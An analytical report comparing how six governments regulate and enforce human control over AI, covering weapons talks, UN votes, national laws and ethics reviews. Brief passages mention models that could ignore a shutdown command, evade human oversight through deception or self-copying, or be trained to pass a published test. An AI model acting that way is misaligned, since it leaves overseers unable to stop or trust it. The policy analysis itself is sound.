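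Accuracy is a serious argument for autonomous weapons. If tired soldiers hit the wrong target in five attacks out of a hundred and a drone did so in two, forbidding the drone would lead to more deaths. No rule in the existing laws of war requires a human to fire the weapon. But Russia's statement contains no such figures, and a drone's error rate on a test range may be a poor guide to its performance in a crowded town.

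The International Committee of the Red Cross objects to letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions, however accurate it is. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that this is wrong in itself and "not something that you can fix with better technology". She added that a commander must remain accountable because nobody can hold a machine accountable.

Russia's code for civilian AI forbids AI Actors to delegate moral choices to a machine, which puts it closer to Hinds's position than to that of Russia's own diplomats. In New York the Russian delegate complained of an "unwarranted emphasis on the role of human rights and ethical aspects". The military exemption makes the two positions formally compatible, but it also means that the rule against delegating moral choices does not apply to the decisions where it would matter most.

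### China's five features, tested on one drone

China supports banning very few autonomous weapons. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states should prohibit, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. It describes unacceptable weapons by five features and proposes a legal ban on those that have all five.

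One example is a loitering munition, a small drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Suppose a soldier marks a ten-kilometre square on a map, selects artillery as the target and launches the drone with three kilograms of explosive. The drone recognises guns by their shape and attacks without further approval, but the soldier can call it off by radio.

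| Feature | Meaning in the Chinese paper | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control "during the entire process of executing a task" | No, because the soldier can intervene |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can end the operation once it has started | No, while the radio works |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, because it looks for guns |
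| Evolution | It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No, because its software stays the same in flight |

The drone has one of the five features, so China's proposed ban would not cover it. If the manufacturer removes the radio so that the enemy cannot jam it, nobody can intervene or stop the attack, but the drone still has only three of the features. (It arguably has two, since the soldier chose the box and the target, which may count as control over part of the task.) If the manufacturer also removes the target recognition, so that the drone dives at anything warm, it has four. The existing laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, but China's ban would still not apply unless the drone also taught itself new abilities while flying.

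Hardly any army would want the resulting weapon, because it might attack the brigade that launched it. China would therefore give up very little by accepting its own ban. The Lieber Institute commentary makes a similar criticism, adding that China is developing many of the weapons the ban would not cover. Other proposals at the 2022 talks went further. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6* describes one that would outlaw any lethal weapon operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, whether or not it learned or killed indiscriminately.

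*China's position on autonomous weapons* reports interviews in which Chinese delegates denied that the definition was narrow, because they expected rapid progress to produce weapons with no human oversight soon, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. This answers the criticism that the ban covers only hypothetical weapons, but it doesn't explain why a weapon that nobody can stop should stay legal unless it also kills indiscriminately and learns.

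The paper's description of acceptable weapons is stricter than its ban. Such weapons may have "a high degree of autonomy", but people must be able to suspend them at any time, and they must comply with the laws of war. The drone without a radio fails this test but is not covered by the ban, so it fits neither of the paper's two categories. Even the original drone fails whenever the enemy jams its radio, as happens constantly in modern war. If China treated the test for acceptable weapons as a binding rule, it would have one of the more demanding positions in Geneva. Instead, the paper lets each country decide its own measures for these weapons.

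The same passage supports the weaker reading of the control clause in the civilian Norms, because it describes even highly autonomous weapons as "always under human control" if people can suspend them and they meet certain other conditions.

China has supported a treaty on autonomous weapons in principle but has been in no hurry to conclude one. *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016) supported a binding protocol. By 2024 China wanted one only "when conditions are ripe", which, in the Lieber Institute commentary's interpretation, means after agreement on definitions and scope. In its *Working paper* (2025), China asks for a balance between "legitimate military security needs and humanitarian concerns" and calls the Convention the most appropriate forum.

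### India, the Gulf and Brazil

India considers a binding treaty premature. It argues that the laws of war already apply, that rules should not stigmatise a technology with peaceful uses, and that any discussion belongs in Geneva, where India's consent is necessary. India has fought wars with its nuclear-armed neighbours China and Pakistan, and does not want to give up a weapon that either might keep. Pakistan has nevertheless supported a treaty for years, and warned at the review conference in November 2026 that the decision on a mandate "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention".

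The Gulf states have argued their case less publicly, so their votes are the best evidence of their position. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates both abstained on the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and Saudi Arabia abstained again in 2024. In 2025 Saudi Arabia also abstained on a milder General Assembly resolution that arranged informal exchanges on military AI, which 167 states supported and Russia opposed, according to the United Nations. The Emirates have a commercial interest as well, because the state-owned arms company EDGE makes loitering munitions.

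Brazil wants binding rules. In September 2025 it told the expert group on behalf of 42 countries that the draft text was a sufficient basis for negotiations and that they were ready to start, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This position can fit with the exemption in Bill 2338, because a domestic ban would make Brazil's army give up a weapon that other armies kept, whereas a treaty would bind the other parties too.

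### Votes and summit declarations

The UN General Assembly has no consensus rule, so a majority can pass resolutions on autonomous weapons. The resolutions are not binding, but they force governments to take a position. The First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes before the full Assembly. The last two columns cover only the six governments compared here.

| Vote | For, against, abstaining | Against | Abstaining |
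|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/241, December 2023 | 152, 4, 11 | Russia, India | China, Saudi Arabia, UAE |
| Resolution 79/62, December 2024 | 166, 3, 15 | Russia | China, India, Saudi Arabia |
| Resolution 80/57, December 2025 | 164, 6, 7 | Russia | China, possibly others |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163, 5, 9 | Russia | Nine states in all |

Computer Weekly reported that the six countries took the same sides in committee in 2023. The vote totals for 2025 come from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), but the Russian and Chinese positions for that year come from the committee vote. Brazil has voted in favour throughout.

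India's move from opposition to abstention in 2024 is the clearest change. It may reflect a milder resolution as much as a change of mind, since the 2024 text mainly called for more consultations. The 2026 resolution went further and called on the parties to the Convention to "advance to negotiations". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) names the five opponents (Russia, the United States, Belarus, North Korea and Israel) but not the nine countries that abstained. China and India therefore did not vote against negotiations, but they may have abstained.

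Russia objects to these resolutions partly over where the talks take place. In its 2024 statement, it accused the sponsors of trying to open a parallel track in New York that would undermine the experts in Geneva. Russia has reason to prefer Geneva, where it can block any decision, to the Assembly, where it can block none. China and India also prefer Geneva.

Governments have also issued voluntary declarations at three summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. China endorsed the declaration from The Hague in 2023, but not those from Seoul in 2024 or A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. India endorsed neither of the first two, and the hosts did not invite Russia to either summit. About sixty countries backed each of the first two declarations, but only 35 of the 85 at A Coruña signed the third, and the United States was not among them. The Hague text was a general call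 to use military AI responsibly. The later texts were more detailed, and China seems to have found them harder to endorse.

### The Geneva decision of 21 November 2026

The Convention's review conference met from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do next. The expert group had agreed in September on elements for a possible instrument. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that all 128 states joined that consensus. Brazil and six other countries then proposed 25 days of negotiations to produce a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable ending in 2028.

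According to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026), Russia delayed the opening day of the talks by objecting to the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers. The United States proposed spending five years on voluntary guidelines. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed through the last night. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements", then "an instrument". At about two in the morning the text still had states negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both that phrase and the word "negotiate", and by half past three both had been removed.

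The parties finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. This wording would allow them to finish with a list of good practices, whereas agreeing to negotiate a protocol would have meant accepting that the result should be a treaty. They also left open which weapons the instrument would cover, whether it would prohibit any, and how much human control it would require.

Accounts differ on who was to blame. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Guardian report, *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), diplomats quoted by the newspaper accused Russia of deliberate filibustering but thought the Americans were looking for a compromise. The summary also lists China among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to have one. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States and argues that the outcome gives either of them a veto over binding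 rules. His newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but his point about the veto follows directly from the consensus rule. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters that the agreement was a "significant achievement". Her view is defensible because the mandate doesn't exclude a treaty and Russia accepted a process with an end date.

Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one among themselves outside the Geneva talks, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could move faster without Russia's veto. But Russia, China, India and the United States have joined neither of those treaties, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably start without them too.

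### The decision to use nuclear weapons

China and the United States have agreed on one military limit. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The statement is political and does not provide for inspections or penalties.

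It was also an easy promise for both leaders, since neither wanted to hand that decision to another person or a machine. Loitering munitions are different because an army gains speed by letting them choose targets, and because the enemy can jam a drone that needs a radio link. According to the American side, President Donald Trump and Xi discussed human control of autonomous weapons in the week of the Geneva conference, as Bot Mutiny reports, but the United States still would not accept a binding treaty.

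The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the systems that inform it. Suppose a president receives a software warning that forty missiles will land in ten minutes. The president decides whether to retaliate, but has no time to check whether the software has mistaken satellites for an attack. In 2025 the General Assembly went further and demanded human control and oversight of nuclear "command, control and communications systems", including those that use AI. According to the United Nations, the United States and the United Kingdom voted against the resolution, and 44 states abstained.

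## How the codes are enforced

In most of the six countries, a civilian company that ignores the control clauses faces no penalty under the ethics code itself. Any risk comes from other laws, from the officials who license its products, or from losing a status it wants. The main exception is China, which since April 2026 has required many AI projects to pass an ethics review. One of the review questions is whether people can control the system.

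### Russia: 1,294 signatures

An organisation that joins the Russian code goes on a public register and appoints an ethics officer. According to the website of the *AI Ethics Code*, 1,294 organisations have signed, up from about 250 in October 2023 and more than 900 in 2025. In 2024, soon after the total had passed 400, another 423 joined at a single technology congress. It seems unlikely that anyone examined the AI systems of all 423 beforehand.

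The site's news pages cover signings, forums and recommendations, but no sanctions or expulsions. One of the commission's working groups is responsible for assessing whether signatories comply. The group's members include Andrey Neznamov, who chairs the commission and is a managing director at Sberbank, which develops the GigaChat model. Members of the public can report unethical uses of AI to the commission, which promises to review each message and reply. A reply may embarrass a company, but the commission cannot fine it or take its product off the market.

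### Russia's AI law, from March to September 2026

The draft law that the Ministry of Digital Development published on 18 March 2026 would have given officials such powers. According to BGP, operators of AI systems would have had to record incidents, name the people responsible for safe operation and suspend a dangerous system immediately. If officials found a serious threat, they could have carried out an unscheduled inspection and issued binding orders. The draft also banned users from bypassing a system's safety mechanisms. It left the penalties to later legislation and did not apply to defence or state security.

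The consultation closed on 15 April, and a much narrower bill reached the State Duma on 25 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. By then the drafters had dropped compulsory labels on AI-generated content, citizens' right to refuse AI and the provisions on liability. They had also removed a ban on cross-border AI services and a register of "trusted" models, Denuo reports. The register would have admitted only models that met the security services' requirements, and state bodies would have had to choose from it for their most important systems.

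The Duma passed the remaining 13 articles on 8 July, and the president signed them into law later that month as Federal Law 243-FZ. The general provisions took effect on 1 September (ПРАЙМ, *В России с 1 сентября вступили в силу положения о регулировании ИИ*, 2026). Most duties on companies start on 1 March 2027.

The Act covers only large general-purpose models. Its specific safety duties bind only developers whose models have "sovereign" or "national" status, according to Pepeliaev Group. These developers must keep the model secure, document its limits and write operating rules, including a procedure for taking it out of service. That procedure is the closest the Act comes to the code's clause on human supervision. A company that doesn't want either status only has to let users label the content they generate and tell them who owns that content.

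A Russian-controlled company must carry out every stage of a sovereign model's development itself and be able to reproduce the whole process, including training. A national model may contain foreign components if they have an open-source licence, so a Moscow firm could build one on Alibaba's Qwen. Both kinds of model must process requests and store data in Russian-owned data centres in Russia, and comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

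In late November, Russia's digital ministry published draft rules for checking whether AI models conform to traditional values. TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026) reports that a state research institute, the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, would test the models at public expense. A developer would disclose its model's architecture and size and give the institute unlimited access to the model. The institute would then ask the model test questions and compare its answers with reference answers, partly by using other AI models as graders. The institute would publish the questions and could update them at most once a year, so a developer would have plenty of time to train a model to pass.

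This examination would assess a model's written answers but not whether anyone can stop the model. A model could produce perfect answers about family and patriotism and still fail to respond to a shutdown command.

sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) notes that people who violate the Act will be liable, but that the authorities have not yet set any penalties. For now the government relies on rewards. A successful test would open the way to state support and public contracts, according to BFM.ru's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026). The government may also reserve some uses for models with one of the two statuses, and in November the ministry named four fields where it wants to do so (SecurityLab's *Российский ИИ по обязанности*, 2026). Existing systems could stay in use until September 2032 if their data remains in Russia.

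Losing the status could therefore harm Sberbank or Yandex far more than a fine. But the government would use this pressure mainly to secure Russian ownership, Russian servers and approved values, and only to a small extent to secure human control of the machine.

### China's ethics review, step by step

On 3 April 2026, China's industry ministry and nine other agencies issued trial Measures on the ethical review of AI projects. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* translates all 37 articles. The Measures apply to research and development that may pose ethical risks to such things as human dignity, public order, life and health, so a hospital that only buys a finished product is probably not covered.

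Suppose a company in Hefei is developing software that sets insulin doses for hospital patients without waiting for a nurse.

The company must first have an ethics committee with experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law, and must enable it to work independently. A company too small for this can pay an outside "service centre" to do the review.

The project's leader then submits an application, which has to explain how the algorithm works, where the data comes from, how the company will test the product and who will use it. It also includes an assessment of the ethical risks, an emergency plan and a signed promise to follow research ethics.

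At least five committee members meet to review the application. If the risks are no greater than those of daily life, two members can review it under a simplified procedure, but insulin dosing would be unlikely to qualify. The committee has 30 days from accepting the application to approve the project, approve it with changes or reject it, and can extend the deadline in complex cases. The applicant has three working days to appeal, and if the grounds are sufficient, the committee makes a new decision within seven.

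Controllability and trustworthiness is one of six headings that the committee must consider, next to human well-being, fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy. It contains three questions:

- Can the system cope with open environments, extreme situations and interference? Here the committee might ask what the software does when a glucose sensor slips off a patient's arm.
- Can users "control, guide, and intervene in" its basic operation? A nurse should presumably be able to change or stop a dose.
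- Has the company prepared plans for continuous monitoring and for emergencies?

These questions are more useful than simply requiring human control, because an engineer can answer them with a demonstration, but they set no standard for passing. One committee might insist that the nurse approve every dose above a certain size, while another might accept a cancel button three menus deep. "Users" is also ambiguous, since the nurse operates the software but the patient receives the insulin.

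After approval, the project leader must report any change in the risks, and the committee should review the project again, generally at least once a year. The committee can suspend or terminate the work.

### Outside experts, and who can avoid them

An annex lists three kinds of development that also need a review by outside experts:

- systems that integrate humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
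- systems that can influence public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or personal health

The insulin software belongs to the third kind. Once the company's own committee has approved the project, the company applies to the provincial authorities, which organise a group of experts to judge within 30 days whether the committee's opinion is reasonable and complies with the rules. The committee then makes the final decision based on the experts' opinion. The two reviews together could take about two months. Afterwards the committee must check the project roughly every six months instead of every twelve.

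Under Article 26, a company may skip the review by outside experts if its work is already subject to registration, filing or approval under other rules that include ethical requirements. The company's own committee must still review the work. The article mentions generative AI, recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis, which covers deepfakes and similar content. Developers of chatbots and news feeds are likely to benefit most, because they already file with the authorities. The exemption avoids duplicate paperwork, but the other rules were written mainly to regulate content, and an official who checks a chatbot for forbidden political opinions may never ask whether anybody can interrupt it.

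Geopolitechs compares China's system to the regulation of medicines. Both involve repeated checks, but a drug company cannot approve its own drug, whereas most AI projects in China will go before a committee that the developer appoints and pays for. Its members may know of commercial pressure to approve a project, such as a launch date promised to investors. The government limits this problem by requiring companies to register their committees on a national platform and report on their work every year, which at least gives officials a record to inspect after an accident.

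The Measures contain no fines of their own. Article 32 refers violations to other laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. Under the law on scientific progress, authorities can order an organisation to correct unethical research, recover public funding and confiscate illegal gains. In serious cases they can temporarily bar people from state-funded research. The personal information law allows much larger fines, up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover, but a company that had only left out an override button would not obviously have broken that law.

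### India: existing regulators

India's 2025 Guidelines rely on voluntary commitments and existing regulators. They propose an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy between ministries and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee to advise it. Neither body can fine companies, nor can the AI Safety Institute.

Regulators of particular industries can do more. The Reserve Bank already supervises how banks manage risk, so it could order a bank to stop using an agent that staff could not override. India also regulates medical software as a medical device, so the Hefei company would need official permission to sell its insulin software there. A firm selling a recruitment tool that staff could not override would have no comparable regulator. The data protection law will apply to the firm from May 2027, with fines of up to 2.5 billion rupees, but it does not require human control.

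The advantage of this arrangement over a single AI regulator is that the Reserve Bank knows what a dangerous payment system looks like and can act under powers that banks already take seriously. But protection is uneven, because the control clause has force only where a regulator existed before AI arrived.

### The Gulf: badges and self-assessment

In Saudi Arabia, SDAIA encourages organisations to assess themselves against its 2023 Principles and awards them graded ethics badges based on how fully they have adopted the Principles. A software firm can put its badge on its website and in bids for contracts, but no law requires it to have one. Government bodies have more reason to take part, because SDAIA also measures their progress in using data and AI.

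The badges reward organisations for having procedures, such as a risk assessment and a named person responsible for AI. These procedures can improve a product, but they are easier to document than human control of the system. A firm may truthfully report that it has a policy on human oversight even if its staff have never tried to stop the system. Only the draft Responsible AI Policy would turn this encouragement into binding rules.

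Dubai has had a self-assessment tool since 2019. Developers answer questions about their system and receive suggestions for improving it, and nobody outside the company has to check the answers. In 2025 the city announced that its government bodies would work only with AI companies that hold a newer certificate, the Dubai AI Seal. But the Seal mainly confirms that a company does real AI business and ranks it by its economic contribution, so it offers little protection against a system that nobody can override.

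The exception in the Emirates is the Dubai International Financial Centre, where companies that break Regulation 10 can reportedly face fines. Companies outside the zone don't have to follow it.

### Brazil: large fines, no law yet

The Senate's version of Bill 2338 would create a national system of AI regulation, with the data protection authority coordinating it and industry regulators applying it in their own fields. A company that broke the rules could face a fine of up to 50 million reais per violation, or up to 2 per cent of its group's revenue in Brazil. The authorities could also suspend the development, supply or operation of the company's AI system.

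These penalties would apply to the duties on human supervision, so an operator could be penalized if its staff could not interrupt a high-risk system. None of the other five countries has a nationwide rule like that.

But the Chamber of Deputies has put off its vote on the bill, and if it changes the text, the Senate must consider the bill again before the president can sign it. Under the Senate's version, most duties would take effect two years after publication. Even if the two chambers agree quickly, Brazilian companies would be unlikely to face fines for poor human supervision before late 2028.

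Meanwhile the data protection law applies, and the authority has enforced it. In July 2024 it ordered Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to stop using Brazilians' posts to train AI, with a daily fine of 50,000 reais for non-compliance. Meta suspended some of its AI features in Brazil. The authority lifted the ban in August, after the company agreed to notify users and make it easier for them to object. But the order concerned people's control over their data, and the authority could not have used the same powers against a factory robot without a stop button.

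### What a developer risks

The ranking below applies to a developer that ignores the control clauses but does not deliberately break any other rule. It leaves out the licences that all six countries require in some form for products such as medical devices and cars.

| Rank | Country | What the developer risks now | What could change this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | China | Rejection or suspension of the project, and penalties under other laws | A longer list of work that needs outside experts |
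| 2 | UAE | Fines in one free zone, if the system uses personal data | Planned amendments to Regulation 10 |
| 3 | Brazil | Orders and fines under the data protection law, if personal data is involved | Bill 2338, with fines of up to 50 million reais |
| 4 | India | Action by an industry regulator, where there is one | Data protection fines from May 2027 |
| 5 | Saudi Arabia | A lower badge or none, and data protection fines if personal data is involved | The draft Responsible AI Policy |
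| 6 | Russia | Nothing under the code, and no penalties yet under the Act | Penalties under the Act, and fields reserved for Russian models |

Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia rank close together, and their order depends on the product. For example, the enforcement risk is higher in India than in Brazil for a bank's supplier, but lower for a social network. Russia ranks last on its AI rules alone, though its data protection law also restricts automated decisions. Brazil could rank first if it enacts the Senate's text, because its fines would then apply directly to breaches of the human supervision rules.

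### Are the codes only for show?

Critics say that companies sign ethics codes to look responsible, and that governments publish them to look modern or to put off making laws. Signatures don't disprove this, because a company that wanted only publicity would sign too. Better evidence against it would be a product that a company changed, delayed or withdrew because of a code.

Such cases are hard to find, but there are several under binding rules. Meta changed how it treated Brazilian users under an order from the data protection authority. ByteDance and Alibaba disabled customised human-like agents shortly before China's rules on them took effect. In November 2023 the Russian health regulator suspended Botkin.AI, a program for analysing medical scans, because it might endanger patients. The regulator acted under the rules for medical devices, although the ethics code had been in place for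 two years.

The Russian code also helps to promote Russia's image abroad. According to the *AI Ethics Code* website, the foreign ministry has hosted a meeting on AI ethics, 33 organisations from 22 countries joined on a single occasion, and an international expert council has 40 members from 23 countries. This shows that the code is useful to its sponsors even if no developer changes anything, though it doesn't make the code insincere.

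Some of the evidence is bound to be missing, however. If an ethics officer at a Russian bank persuades her colleagues to add a human check to a lending program, the bank has little reason to announce that the first version lacked one. The commission has also issued recommendations on driverless cars and algorithmic transparency, and some engineers may have followed them. The charge therefore fits what is publicly known about the Russian code, but it has not been proved.

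A better defence of the codes is that soft rules can become binding. China's 2021 Norms had a section on making AI controllable and trustworthy but no means of enforcing it. General Measures on ethics review followed in 2023, and the AI Measures of 2026 require a committee to examine a project's "controllability and trustworthiness" before the project goes ahead. The 2026 text cites the 2023 Measures as part of its legal basis but doesn't cite the Norms, so its link to the Norms is the shared wording and the role of the science ministry, which oversaw the committee behind the Norms and now coordinates ethics supervision nationally.

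The Measures leave out the Norms' right to terminate a system at any time and their demand that AI always be under human control. These were the most absolute parts of a broad principle that officials had to turn into requirements a committee could check.

A code's principles can also fail to become binding law, as in Russia. The Russian code says people should be able to prevent a machine's harmful actions. The March draft included a similar duty to suspend a dangerous system, but the summaries of the Act list no such duty. According to ПРАЙМ, the Act also gives developers of sovereign and national models the right to help write ethical rules for AI, so the companies with the most to lose from a strict clause on human control will have a say in the next one.

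## What these governments have agreed with each other

The six governments have also signed joint texts on AI, sometimes alongside their rivals. Nearly all are political declarations, so a government that ignores one loses some credibility at most. The texts' wording on human control has changed a good deal since 2019.

### From Osaka to the United Nations

In June 2019, G20 leaders meeting in Osaka welcomed a set of AI principles. Brazil, China, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia belong to the G20, but the United Arab Emirates does not. The principles call for safeguards "such as capacity for human determination", suited to the context. That phrase could cover a clerk who approves every payment or a director who only sets the goal.

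The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 was the first of these texts to concentrate on the most capable models. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed it at a summit in Britain, including all of the six governments except Russia. The declaration lists "appropriate human oversight" among a dozen matters that need attention. It also warns of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", but gives no one a duty to maintain control.

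Ministers were more specific in a statement from Seoul in May 2024. They warned of models that might "evade human oversight" through deception or by copying themselves without permission, and planned to identify thresholds at which such risks become severe. India, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates endorsed the statement, but China, Russia and Brazil did not. It is probably the clearest description of loss of control that any of the six countries has endorsed with other governments.

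The thresholds did not appear at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. China, India, Brazil and the Emirates signed its declaration, which dealt more with access and sustainability. Britain refused to sign, although the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that it had championed the Bletchley text. The British government complained that the Paris text was unclear on governance and avoided hard questions about national security.

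The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024 without a vote, which means only that no government insisted on one. The first, drafted by the United States and passed in March, encourages "promoting human oversight", for example through the review of automated decisions or, where appropriate, a human alternative. This is a softer version of the right to have a person review an automated decision, such as a refused loan. The second, drafted by China and passed in July, is mainly about helping poorer countries build and use AI.

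In September 2024 the Assembly also adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which governments promised to promote "robust human oversight" of AI. Russia distanced itself from the consensus. It had tried to add a paragraph on non-interference in states' domestic affairs to the wider agreement containing the Compact, but the Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider the amendment.

The Compact led to two new UN bodies. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise research without prescribing policy. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and other groups, first in Geneva in July 2026 and then in New York in 2027. Neither body can inspect laboratories or make rules. The panel could still be useful if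 it gave governments a shared account of what a loss of control would look like, since they cannot agree to prevent something that each describes differently.

### BRICS and the New Delhi summit

BRICS is a group of emerging economies named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The United Arab Emirates joined in 2024. Saudi Arabia did not formally accept the group's invitation to join, but it has taken part in meetings.

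At their summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, the leaders issued the BRICS Leaders' Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence, in which they promised to foster a "harmonious human-machine relationship, with ultimate authority and oversight from humans". The summit's main declaration underlined the statement's significance (BRICS, 2025). "Ultimate authority" is firmer than anything in the Bletchley text, but it still allows a machine to act alone all day, provided that somebody could overrule it in the end. "Harmonious human-machine relationship" resembles "human-machine harmony", a phrase from China's Governance Principles of 2019, so a text that India and Brazil signed probably borrows Chinese wording.

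The statement applies "strictly" to non-military uses. In a paragraph on artificial general intelligence, under a heading that calls for prudence, the leaders warned that if only a few actors held such systems, inequality could grow and other countries could become technologically dependent. This concern applies even if the systems obey their owners perfectly. The leaders did not mention the risk that the owners might lose control of them.

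In May 2026 the BRICS foreign ministers committed their countries to carrying out the statement, according to NDTV. The leaders met again in New Delhi in September. Xinhua's summary of their declaration, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026), reports only that they saw "immense opportunities" in AI for growth and development. BISEP's *Xi pitches AI vision at BRICS summit as China competes with U.S*, a digest of a Japan Times article, also reports a call for cooperation to make AI accessible, safe, secure, inclusive and reliable. Neither summary mentions human control.

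New Delhi had already hosted a much larger gathering in February, the AI Impact Summit. All six governments, the United States and Britain endorsed its declaration. The text published by the AI Impact Summit (2026) lists 89 countries and organisations, and *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, a page on the Indian public information site Vikaspedia, gives a later count of 91. The declaration is the only one on AI outside the United Nations and its agencies that all six have endorsed, and it has no clause on human control or oversight. Its passage on safety recognises "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks that enable innovation.

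At the summit, AI companies separately promised to test their models in more languages and to share anonymised data on how people use them, which should help governments track AI's effects on jobs. Neither promise covers people's ability to stop a model.

The New Delhi declaration most likely has no sentence on human control because the government in Washington had changed. Under President Biden, the United States drafted the General Assembly's text. In New Delhi, the head of President Trump's delegation, Michael Kratsios, said the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, but his government could sign a declaration made up of voluntary initiatives. Modi's government could hardly have objected to a sentence on control, since he told the same summit to keep the command of AI "in our own hands". The number of signatories doesn't explain the omission either, because the whole General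 Assembly had accepted "human oversight" two years earlier.

| Text | Words on control or oversight | Which of the six accepted it | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20 principles, June 2019 | "Capacity for human determination" | All but the UAE, which is not a member | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "Appropriate human oversight"; "unintended issues of control" | All but Russia | No |
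| UN resolution drafted by the United States, March 2024 | "Promoting human oversight" | All, without a vote | No |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Models that "evade human oversight" | India, Saudi Arabia, UAE | No |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | "Robust human oversight" | All but Russia, which distanced itself | No |
| BRICS statement on AI, July 2025 | "Ultimate authority and oversight from humans" | Brazil, China, India, Russia, UAE | No |
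| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | None | All | No |

### UN, summits or Shanghai

The governments disagree more openly about who should write the rules than about whether humans should be in control. The BRICS leaders put the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and wanted to avoid fragmentation and duplication "at all costs". Less than three weeks later, on 26 July 2025, China proposed a new body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

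When Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, he said that AI "should be under human control" however it evolved, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. Representatives of 29 countries signed the organization's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The official summary, in China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), mentions a "people-centered approach" and developing AI in a beneficial, safe and equitable direction, but does not include Li's phrase about control.

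Unlike the declarations, the agreement is a treaty, but it mostly creates an organisation. SESEC is a European project that monitors Chinese standards. According to its *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a Council takes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The three priorities are building up AI skills and access in developing countries, matching suppliers with buyers, and supporting the UN. A Chinese institute quoted in PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes a larger role in safety, including common rules for classifying the risks of large models. The organisation may take on that role later, but nothing in SESEC's account suggests that it could inspect a member's laboratory.

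Russia and Brazil are founding members, as AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) confirms. Seven more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026). SESEC lists 37 members in all, not including India, Saudi Arabia or the Emirates. Xi invited the BRICS countries to join while in New Delhi in September, but the leaders' declaration did not explicitly endorse his AI proposals, according to BISEP.

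WAICO's members do not all see it in the same way. The headline of *Разумный союз* (2026), an article in Izvestia, a Russian newspaper close to the state, presents it as an alliance of Russia and China to counterbalance the West. Brazil has also belonged since 2020 to the Global Partnership on AI, the OECD-linked group that SESEC describes as WAICO's counterpart.

India avoids taking sides and hosts summits, where it can set the agenda. An editorial in The Hindu, summarised in BISEP's *AI Cooperation*, describes a middle path in which India does not join protests against American models but argues that national rivalries should not steer AI. The Saudi government has worked through a UN agency instead, by hosting UNESCO's ethics forum. In October 2024 the Emirates set out their foreign policy on AI under six headings (progress, cooperation, community, ethics, sustainability and security),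 none of which is human control.

### Sovereignty, chips and a closed door

In the BRICS statement, the leaders support every country's right to set its own rules for AI within its jurisdiction and to build "technological autonomy". The New Delhi summit declaration includes "respecting national sovereignty". The September declaration, as printed in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026), adds respect for the "diversity of national systems and development pathways". Such phrases become a problem when an agreement goes beyond principles and requires a foreign official to enter a data centre and read what is on the machines.

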